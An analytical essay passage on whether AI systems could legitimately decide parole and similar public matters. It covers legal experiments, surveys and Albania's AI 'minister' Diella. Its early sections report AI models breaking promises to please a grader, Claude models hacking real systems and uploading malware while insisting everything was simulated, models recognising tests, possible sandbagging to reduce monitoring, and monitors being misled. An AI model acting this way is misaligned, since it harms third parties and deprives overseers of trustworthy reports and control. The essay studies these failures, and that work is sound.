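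Dilemmas can reveal that a model's priorities differ from most people's, so they are useful for detecting wrong goals. They can't show that the majority's answer is right, or distinguish a model that is moved by moral reasons from one that imitates people well.

### What training rewards

An experiment to tell whether a model has taken on its developers' values or only produces what earns approval needs a situation in which the two would lead to different behavior. Besides human feedback, developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks scored by a grader, usually another program. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves exactly like one that follows the grader. The judge who has merely learned which rulings earn approval is hard to detect for the same reason.

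Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned the reverse. They used training because a capable model might have recognized the test if this information had simply appeared in its instructions.

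Both copies then faced a programming task in which a supervisor made them promise not to use a certain tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, having learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, having learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

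Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. In one example from this stage, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would want the tests to pass, promised not to use the tool and then used it. The model behaved similarly in a second task, where it had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

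The experiment is more convincing because Højmark and colleagues also ran it on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. Its behavior changed much less when the conflict was between two of these other authorities, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anybody's wishes. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

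The result has limits. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the product OpenAI released. The trend was also weaker on some of the programming tasks. The invented documents contained so much about honesty that both early copies broke promises less often than the unaltered model, which makes the early figures harder to interpret. But other models show signs of the same tendency. Training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points, while another model's shift rose only from 2 to 15.

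This study bears most directly on whether a system can know human values without being motivated by them. The late version of o3 could state what its makers wanted, but the grader influenced its behavior more. The model may still have had values. It could have pleased the grader as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

In parole decisions, the practical problem is how such a system would behave without a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing would then tie its behavior to what the developers intended. It might continue as before out of something like habit, or it might not. Weizenbaum's critics could fairly reply that some human officials also behave well only when a superior is watching. But a state can learn a good deal about an official from decades of her life outside the office, and no comparable record exists for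 a model.

### Models that went too far

Experiments of this kind put models in artificial situations, but in 2026 several models did harm outside them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examined four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises that asked them to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

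In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it withdrew that account because the models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. To test what Mythos 5 was responding to, researchers restarted it from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model with no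 task to finish were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown individual results from the incident.

Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that they had goals beyond those tasks or had tried to hide what they did. People have these faults too. A contractor who wants to finish by Friday might persuade himself that the wall he is knocking down isn't load-bearing. An AI system with the same faults that handled parole cases might interpret a doubtful entry in a prisoner's file in whatever way let it close the case.

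The other incidents were less troubling. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed as part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped on its own once it realized the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns. Models like these seem to give some weight to permission and harm, but not enough to reliably override the task.

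How common such behavior is depends on which activity is counted. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious as these four incidents, which involved seven runs in all. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In these tests, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. In both sets of tests, the models were working without their usual safeguards on tasks that called for hacking, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do suggest that a model can behave well in almost all situations and badly in one kind, which an average would hide.

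When Anthropic recreated the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. The later models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which this time was true. Their 30 percent rate is hard to interpret because attacking a simulation harms nobody.

The incidents are the best available evidence of wrong goals, or at least of a right goal pursued too far, but they don't settle whether a model has values of its own. They also show that a company's written values guarantee little, because Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious.

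### What the checks can rule out

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. ITmedia, a Japanese technology outlet, reported that the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would probably have been noticed.

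METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

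It matters which of these reasons is true, because a low risk that rests on what a model can't do is evidence about its power and hardly any evidence about its values. A bank may be safe from a dishonest clerk because he is never alone with the money, but that is no reason to make him manager. METR was considering catastrophes, which take unusual abilities. An AI system that decided parole could keep thousands of people in prison for bad reasons without any unusual ability, because the law would have given it that power.

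AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which makes it harder to test their values directly. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in one test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has also seen its models behave differently in some scenarios because they considered this possibility. The company says that models may recognize tests more often than researchers can tell, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to reduce the monitoring it faces.

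Suppose an AI system with bad values behaved well whenever it suspected a test and badly otherwise. If it suspected 96 percent of tests, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting through 100 of them without a lapse, so testers who ran that many would almost certainly catch it, provided they could recognize a lapse. If it suspected 99.9 percent, it would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through all 100. A system that was just as suspicious in real use would behave well there too, so the danger comes from a system that can distinguish tests from real use.

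Developers can also monitor a model while it works, rather than test it beforehand. They commonly have a second model read its actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the record of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Written reasoning can also leave out relevant information. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that another Claude model's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

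Models also help to build the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that developers had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each debug the software for its own evaluations. A misaligned model could use this role to sabotage the test meant to expose it, so seeming honest is not enough to justify giving a model the role.

In parole, unlike in most other areas, testers can use real cases. A state could send an AI system the files of actual prisoners for a year while a human board made the binding decisions. If the state did not tell the system who was deciding, the system could not work it out from the files. The state could learn how the system treats ordinary prisoners and whether it treats them differently when the wording changes. It would learn much less about what the system would do if a governor's office quietly asked it to keep certain people in prison,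 since such a request seldom appears in a year of ordinary files, and an invented one might look like a test.

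## How well AI systems judge and whether people accept their judgments

The closest evidence on how AI systems judge, short of a trial on real parole files, comes from experiments that give a language model a case human judges have already decided.

### An appeal decided by judges, students and a model

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 U.S. federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions of a real case. A precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal question.

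The judges upheld the decision against the unsympathetic defendant 45 percentage points more often than against the sympathetic one, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. With only about 16 judges for each defendant, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 75 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. The precedent was also weak, so the experiment doesn't show that judges ignore the law. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

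*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 elite American law students and found the opposite pattern. The precedent influenced the students, but sympathy did not.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to GPT-4o. Like the students' decisions, the model's were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to take sympathy into account. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

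### Obedience to the law or a lack of mercy

This result can count in GPT-4o's favor. If two men did the same thing and only the likeable one wins his appeal, the court has treated like cases differently, whereas GPT-4o would have given both men the same ruling. The man who lost also can't challenge the reason he lost, because the judges left it out of their opinions.

Posner drew a less flattering lesson in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Perhaps experienced judges have learned when following a precedent would be unjust. But that argument assumes experience made them wiser, when it may only have made them more confident in their first impressions.

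The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from leniency toward the sympathetic defendant and how much from harshness toward the unsympathetic one, because no version of the case had a neutral defendant. Suppose judges upheld the decision 85 percent of the time for the unsympathetic man and 40 percent for the sympathetic one. If judges who knew nothing about the defendant's character would also uphold it 85 percent of the time, the whole gap would be leniency, and we might call it mercy. But if that neutral rate were 40 percent, the whole gap would be extra harshness toward a man the judges disliked.

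Parole differs from this appeal because the law tells a parole board to consider a prisoner's remorse and reform, so a system that followed the law strictly would have to weigh them. It would miss only the mercy that goes beyond the law, such as releasing a man whose daughter is dying even though he meets none of the criteria.

Posner attributes the formalism to models learning the "official story" of the law from judicial opinions, which don't always give the judges' real motives. This complicates the earlier argument that any knowledge affecting people's judgments must leave traces a machine can learn from. Sympathy left a trace in the judges' decisions but not in the reasons they gave. A system that learned from complete case files and their outcomes could detect it, but one that learned mainly from published opinions might treat precedent as the only thing judges care about.

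### What newer models do

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute about a car accident, in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. Some versions placed the case in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened, and others in South Dakota, whose looser standard pointed to the law of the state where both parties lived. *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech technology publication Computertrends, gives the share of decisions that followed the law.

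| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 U.S. federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges did about as well as chance. Their results come from an earlier experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which gave them 50 minutes and realistic materials. They often departed from the law, but apparently not out of mercy, since the experiment found no evidence that sympathy for either party affected them.

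Posner and Saran suggest that a judge applying a standard has some discretion and may use it to avoid a result that seems wrong. That could explain some of the South Dakota decisions. But *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, shows that the judges also departed from the Wyoming rule, which leaves no such discretion. GPT-4.1, which is not generally credited with practical wisdom, followed the law about as often as the judges did. The best models are better than the judges at applying the law to this kind of question.

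Many cases require a judge to balance the law against justice, and the models have done worse at this. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People gave some weight to both law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would decide made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

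If a parole system behaved this way, one sentence in its instructions might affect its decisions more than anything in a prisoner's file. The system would apply a very different policy if a legislature told it to "reach a just result" rather than "apply the criteria", although human board members might treat the two phrases as nearly the same.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually a virtue in a judge, but a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of human panels would release a certain prisoner. If he goes before a new panel each year for three years, he has a 66 percent chance of release. A fully consistent system that refused him the first year would refuse him the next two years as well, unless something in his file changed.

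More recent models do better on real cases. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries and had law professors and practicing lawyers write three judgments for each. One recorded what the court had decided, another applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and the third argued from grounds the law did not support. Tu and colleagues then checked which of the three each model's decision most resembled. GPT-5.6's decision most resembled the court's in 93.75 percent of the 128 evaluation cases, and it gave the same sentence as the court in 85 percent. In seven of its eight misses, its decision most resembled the judgment that ignored circumstances. Smaller open models missed more often, mostly by relying on unsupported grounds.

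So the best models no longer ignore circumstances, though they still tend to be too rigid in the rare cases they get wrong. But the cases were over and recordings of them were public, so the models' training data may include reports of some of them, even though Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes. The scoring also compares only results, so a model could match the court for reasons that have nothing to do with justice, which is what Weizenbaum meant by decisions reached on bases no human being should accept. And if these courts gave likeable defendants shorter sentences, a model that matched the courts perfectly would do the same.

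*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 article in *Justice Quarterly*, has a similar problem because it took judges' average sentence as its benchmark. It found that every model came closer to the average than the judges did, but that makes the models better judges only if the average is roughly right. If five judges gave the same man two, three, four, five and six years, the average would be four years, and the judges would miss it by 1.2 years on average. A model that gave four and a half years would miss it by only half a year. But if the right sentence was two years, the model would be off by two and a half years and the judges by only two on average.

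Models can also disagree with each other. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five systems whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if he can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 percent of cases. Respected legal theorists defend both answers. A state that chose between these two models on price would also be choosing a view of how binding promises are, probably without any legislator noticing.

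No answer key exists for such a question. In a paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that judging can't be reduced to computation where the law rests on values that people still dispute. They point to situations the law did not anticipate, standards too imprecise to decide the case, and considerations with no common measure. Mercy and public safety, for example, can't be measured on the same scale. The accident experiment, in which GPT-5 did so well, had none of these difficulties. Alston and Lehr's argument explains why a high score on cases without them is weak evidence that a model would handle them well, though it doesn't show that a model would handle them badly.

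### Advice that people prefer

When a question has no answer key, researchers can ask people which answer they find better. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o respond to 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked Americans to rate both sets of advice. Participants found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

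This result should surprise anyone who thinks that advice from a machine must sound hollow. Sparrow would reply that it shows only how the words read, and that an adviser has to stand behind them. In practice, a reader who sees one polished answer also can't tell whether the model would have recommended the opposite if the letter had been worded differently, and some models have shown that bias. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that models' fluent writing conceals how far they fall short of what legal interpretation requires.

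The participants also did not have to live with the consequences of the advice. Someone deciding whether to report her own brother to the police might judge both answers very differently than they did, and she would later find out how well the advice she followed had worked.

### Objections to a machine that decides

Kurt Gray, one of Dillion's co-authors, had earlier helped produce the best-known evidence that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) reported nine studies about machines that made choices in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred a human to decide, partly because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. They objected even when the machine's decision turned out well.

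Participants were more accepting of a machine that only advised a person, or one that seemed more expert or more capable of experience, but their aversion was hard to remove entirely. The two results may fit together because people can admire a machine's advice and still not want it to make the final decision. The studies were done before the public had used language models, so they are weak evidence of how strong the aversion is now. Participants in 2018 had to imagine a machine that could discuss a moral problem, whereas most people today have used one.

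*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) examines what would make an AI judge seem fairer. In two experiments, ordinary people read descriptions of legal proceedings that varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. People rated the proceedings with human judges as fairer, but a hearing and an easy-to-understand decision both narrowed the gap. In some comparisons, a proceeding with an AI judge and these features seemed about as fair as one with a human judge and without them.

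A state that can afford hearings could also offer them before human judges, so the fair comparison would be with a human judge who also listens and explains. The participants preferred human judges more because they thought them more accurate and thorough than because they doubted that a machine could understand a party's point of view. That is closer to Moor's concern with competence than to Weizenbaum's fear that the machine would be alien. It also suggests that the gap would shrink if people learned that AI judges made fewer mistakes, although Bigman and Gray's participants still objected to machines whose decisions had good results.

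None of these participants had anything at stake, such as custody of a child or release from prison, and people who think a procedure is fair on paper may feel differently when a decision goes against them. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept even unfavorable decisions if the authorities explain them intelligibly and seem neutral and respectful. This gives some reason to expect that hearings and explanations would also help people accept losing before an AI judge. But Tyler studied human authorities, and a prisoner may not take courtesy from a machine as a sign of respect.

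### More trust and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied people's attitudes toward the state, not only toward individual decisions. They analyzed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read three descriptions of government work: handling taxes, handling welfare and assessing risk in bail decisions. In some descriptions, human officials did the work. In others, AI did it, and the text emphasized the benefits of using AI. The rest described the same benefits but added a paragraph on one danger: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that people might not be able to challenge the decisions, or that nobody could see how the system reached them.

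When participants read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but their sense of losing control over government also rose, by 0.36 points.

Mentioning any of the dangers had a much larger effect. The sense of lost control averaged 4.14 with human officials, 5.36 when people read that they might not be able to challenge the AI, and 5.43 with either of the other warnings. These increases of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations are large for the effect of reading one paragraph. Trust fell below its level with human officials, and 66 to 71 percent of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

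The dangers closely match three conditions for legitimate delegation: the ability to take power back, contestability and reasons. Ordinary people seem to care about the same things as the philosophers, at least once somebody points them out. But Wuttke and colleagues did not include a version in which human officials were secretive or impossible to challenge. People who read that the state won't hear complaints may feel less in control whether its decisions come from a machine or a clerk. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from AI.

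The survey also measured only immediate reactions, and half the participants finished it in six and a half minutes or less. Wuttke and colleagues suspect that governments will win people over with faster service and lose them later as the dangers become more visible, which they call "failure by success". That prediction is about years of contact with a system, and the survey used warnings as a stand-in for that experience. People might equally get used to the system and stop noticing how little control they have.

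The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI, regularly polls around a thousand people from dozens of countries in its Global Dialogues. In 2025, respondents were more inclined to trust their AI chatbots than their elected representatives. They also trusted the chatbots more than the companies that make them.

Trust in a chatbot is hard to compare with trust in an elected representative. A chatbot helps with a letter or a recipe, and the user can close the window if the answer is bad, while a representative raises taxes and votes on prison terms. A chatbot might quickly lose its lead if it began refusing people parole. The ranking also depends on how people feel about their politicians, so a corruption scandal could move the chatbot ahead even if the chatbot had not improved. A government might still be tempted to treat such a finding as a mandate, and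 Albania has already given an AI system the title of minister.

### Why acceptance does not settle the question

Even a perfect survey would measure only perceived legitimacy. For much of American history, the law kept women off juries, and most of the public seems to have found this normal. Their acceptance didn't make it right for all-male juries to judge women. In the 1950s, many white Southerners denied that the Supreme Court had any right to end school segregation, but their denial did not take that right away. Even if 90 percent of citizens approved of the parole system, a prisoner with no way to appeal would still be under the power of a system he could not challenge.

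Public opinion can still be evidence about legitimacy. If prisoners in a survey can't tell whether the system treated them as equals, it may be failing Christiano's test of recognizable equality, not just getting bad publicity. People's complaints can also point to real defects, such as having nobody to hear an appeal, though a complaint's importance depends on whether it is sound rather than on how many people make it.

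Acceptance also matters in practice. A system that everyone despises may be unable to do its job, because released prisoners will ignore its conditions and guards will resent carrying out its orders. Abiri observes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face such a crisis. That would be a good reason to delay the parole law, even for someone who believed the system had every right to decide.

Acceptance is most informative when it comes from prisoners the system has refused. A state could interview them a year later and compare their answers with those of prisoners whom a human board had refused. A prisoner who expects the system to decide his next application has a reason to praise it, so his answers may overstate his acceptance. And if refused prisoners found an invented reason as fair as a true one, their satisfaction would show only that the reasons were well written.

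## Positions that governments have given to AI systems or closed to them

In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama of Albania presented an AI system, Diella, as a member of his new cabinet. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, had launched Diella that January to guide people through e-Albania, the website where they apply for official documents. Rama wanted it to take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Channels TV's *'I'm Not Here To Replace People,' Albania's AI Minister Speaks To Parliament* reports that he promised Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, which would then be "100 per cent corruption-free". Under that promise, Diella would have been at least a decider under review, and perhaps one without review.

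### A minister in the prime minister's speaking time

The legal documents gave Diella a smaller role than the announcement did. President Bajram Begaj signed one decree appointing Rama as prime minister and another appointing the cabinet. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën* (2026), both named Diella but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". When journalists asked Begaj whether Diella's role violated the constitution, he did not call it a ministerial post, the Associated Press reported in Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025).

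Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama told parliament Diella could address it only during his speaking time, because the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities. Staff then played a video in which the avatar responded to critics who called it unconstitutional. The avatar claimed to embody the constitution's values as rigorously as any human colleague, perhaps more so. It was unclear who had written the speech. Even an unscripted answer would have been poor evidence of Diella's values, since a model's stated values can differ from the choices it makes.

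### A country of cousins

Rama justified Diella by arguing that a machine has no personal ties. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea quotes him telling *The New York Times* in January 2026 that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. He added that Albania is a country of cousins, where it is hard to be completely fair and transparent.

Weizenbaum thought a machine should not judge people because it has not lived a human life. Rama presented this lack of human experience as Diella's main qualification. McCorduck had made a similar point about defendants who expect contempt from human judges, but the argument is stronger for procurement than for courts. An official comparing two offers to resurface a road has to consider price, quality and completion date, and sympathy for either builder would only make the comparison less fair.

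An impartial evaluator prevents favoritism at only one stage of a tender. Suppose a hospital needs 40 ambulances, and the official who writes the requirements has a cousin who sells a model with an unusual door. If the official requires that door, Diella could compare all the offers fairly and the cousin would still win. To prevent this, somebody who knows enough about ambulances to see that the door is unnecessary would have to check the requirements too.

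How the system behaves also depends on who can change its instructions. Prime Minister Edi Rama joked at a conference in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". If a prime minister could change how a system scored bids, his friends might have less to fear from it than from an honest civil servant, though a joke is not evidence that this has happened. Sali Berisha, the opposition leader, asked, "Who will control Diella?" His question is no less valid because he has faced accusations of corruption himself.

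### The agency that built it

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency behind the country's AI minister, were under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

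By August 2026 the prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted anyone. The inquiry was still going on in November, when the former director reported to prosecutors under a court order, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*.

AKSHI runs the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella. If its officials rigged tenders, the same people could have decided what data a procurement system received and how much weight it gave to price. The case therefore undermines the idea that a machine can remove procurement from the control of people with something to gain. It is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, whose development was not among the suspect tenders.

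Another allegation concerns the appeals stage, which no scoring system could protect. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Whether a person or a machine compares the bids, the state has to make it safe for bidders to challenge the results.

### The woman whose face it has

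Diella has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. In February 2026 Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, AKSHI and a state-owned company. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she had agreed to the use of her image for the assistant on e-Albania. She says nobody asked her about using it for a minister. The government called the lawsuit meaningless but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

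Bisha asked Tirana's administrative court to suspend Diella until it ruled, and she is seeking €1 million in compensation. By March, the court had refused the suspension but let the main case continue. Bisha told Reuters that people harassed her online, called her Diella and mistook her for a member of the government.

Bisha's complaint concerns consent to the use of her likeness, not the right to govern. If she won, the government could give Diella another face without changing Diella's legal position. But her complaint has a close parallel in public administration. She gave permission for a modest role, and the state used her likeness for a larger one without asking again. Louisiana similarly introduced its risk score as a planning aid and later made it a bar to parole. In both cases, the people who accepted the first use had not agreed to the second.

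### What the Constitutional Court ruled

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses about Diella. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or law. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the party's group in parliament, had written earlier that the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become a legal act of the state.

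Two weeks before the court announced its decision, Rama conceded much of the principle in a speech at the United Nations. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) quotes him as saying that no machine carries democratic legitimacy and no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. He said that every decision affecting the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and the name of someone who can be called to answer. A year earlier he had promised that Diella would make all decisions on tenders. The two statements are compatible only if a named person can examine and change Diella's decisions, which would bring back the risk of officials favouring their relatives.

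On October 8, 2026, a majority of the court rejected the opposition's request, and the court published its reasons on November 9. It did not decide whether the decrees were constitutional, because it found that these members of parliament had no legal way to bring the case. The court can review general rules, but these clauses concerned only the prime minister. It can settle disputes over powers between branches of government, but the 39 members had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. It can also examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that Diella did not hold one.

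In reaching that last finding, the court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. The judges added that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility for anything an institution does through AI stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power.

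The opposition lost the case and the decrees remain in force, but Albania's Constitutional Court supported much of the opposition's argument by finding that the decrees did not create an AI minister. The ruling allows Diella to advise. It might also allow a system to prepare decisions that take effect unless an official changes them, but the official would have to hold the power and answer for its use.

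Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists what the court expects of any institution that uses AI to exercise public power. The institution must have a clear and foreseeable legal basis, human and institutional oversight, protection against discrimination, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. Much of this matches the conditions for a legitimate delegation, but the list is less specific about how a losing bidder could challenge a result.

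It is uncertain how much weight these remarks will carry. One judge agreed with the outcome but thought the court should have stopped after finding that the clauses were not general rules, because the majority then had no need to examine whether Diella was an officeholder.

Two other judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that the court should have decided the case on its merits, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also denied that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image. They have a point, since a title affects where people take their complaints. A builder who loses a road contract and reads that "Minister Diella" awarded it may not realize that an official is legally responsible.

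The court's majority and dissenters disagreed about whether the decrees had created a minister, but both wanted a person to be answerable. Neither relied on the claim that a machine would choose badly or care about the wrong things.

### What Diella has done

No public record identifies a tender that Diella has decided. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, a summary of a January 2026 *New York Times* article, describes a system that helped people apply for government services and that the government hoped would soon assess which bidder was best qualified. It also cites German policy experts as finding that the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This finding is hard to reconcile with a system that had not begun to assess bids, and may describe what the ministry was supposed to achieve. In August, IntelliNews noted that the government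 had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

On November 17, 2026, the government presented a new model of centralized procurement, with a video message from the avatar. According to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the message cited more than 3 million interactions with citizens since January 2025 and help in issuing more than 160,000 electronically stamped documents. A new version lets people request documents in ordinary language and handles about 20,000 interactions a day. The message described the transformation of procurement as a task still to come. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant for procurement, Gjoni, is also coming.

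Diella has the title of minister, but so far it has done clerical work. These figures suggest that many Albanians find it useful for paperwork, which is a benefit if the alternative is an official who expects a bribe, but they don't measure corruption in tenders. A better test would be whether more companies bid for each contract, since a single bidder is a common warning sign, and whether losing bidders' appeals succeed less often for good reasons rather than because of threats.

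### Arbitrators who may not hand over the decision

Elsewhere, lawmakers and judges have been closing positions to AI systems. If such a rule would make equal sense with a human assistant in the machine's place, it probably doesn't depend on machines having alien values.

From January 2027, California's SB 574 forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision making to generative AI. In arbitration, two parties choose a private judge to settle their dispute and agree in advance to accept the decision, and courts usually review very little of it.

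The reason applies equally to a human assistant. Two companies that choose a retired judge because they trust her judgment would be just as cheated if she let her nephew decide the case, even if he were brilliant, because they agreed to give the power to her. The main problem is therefore lack of consent. Accountability is nearly as important, because the parties wouldn't know whose reasoning they were reading. The law bars AI from both grades of decider. It seems to leave the adviser's role partly open, since an arbitrator who has software sort the exhibits by date has not delegated a decision. But if the software also picks out the ten exhibits that matter, it has probably made part of the decision.

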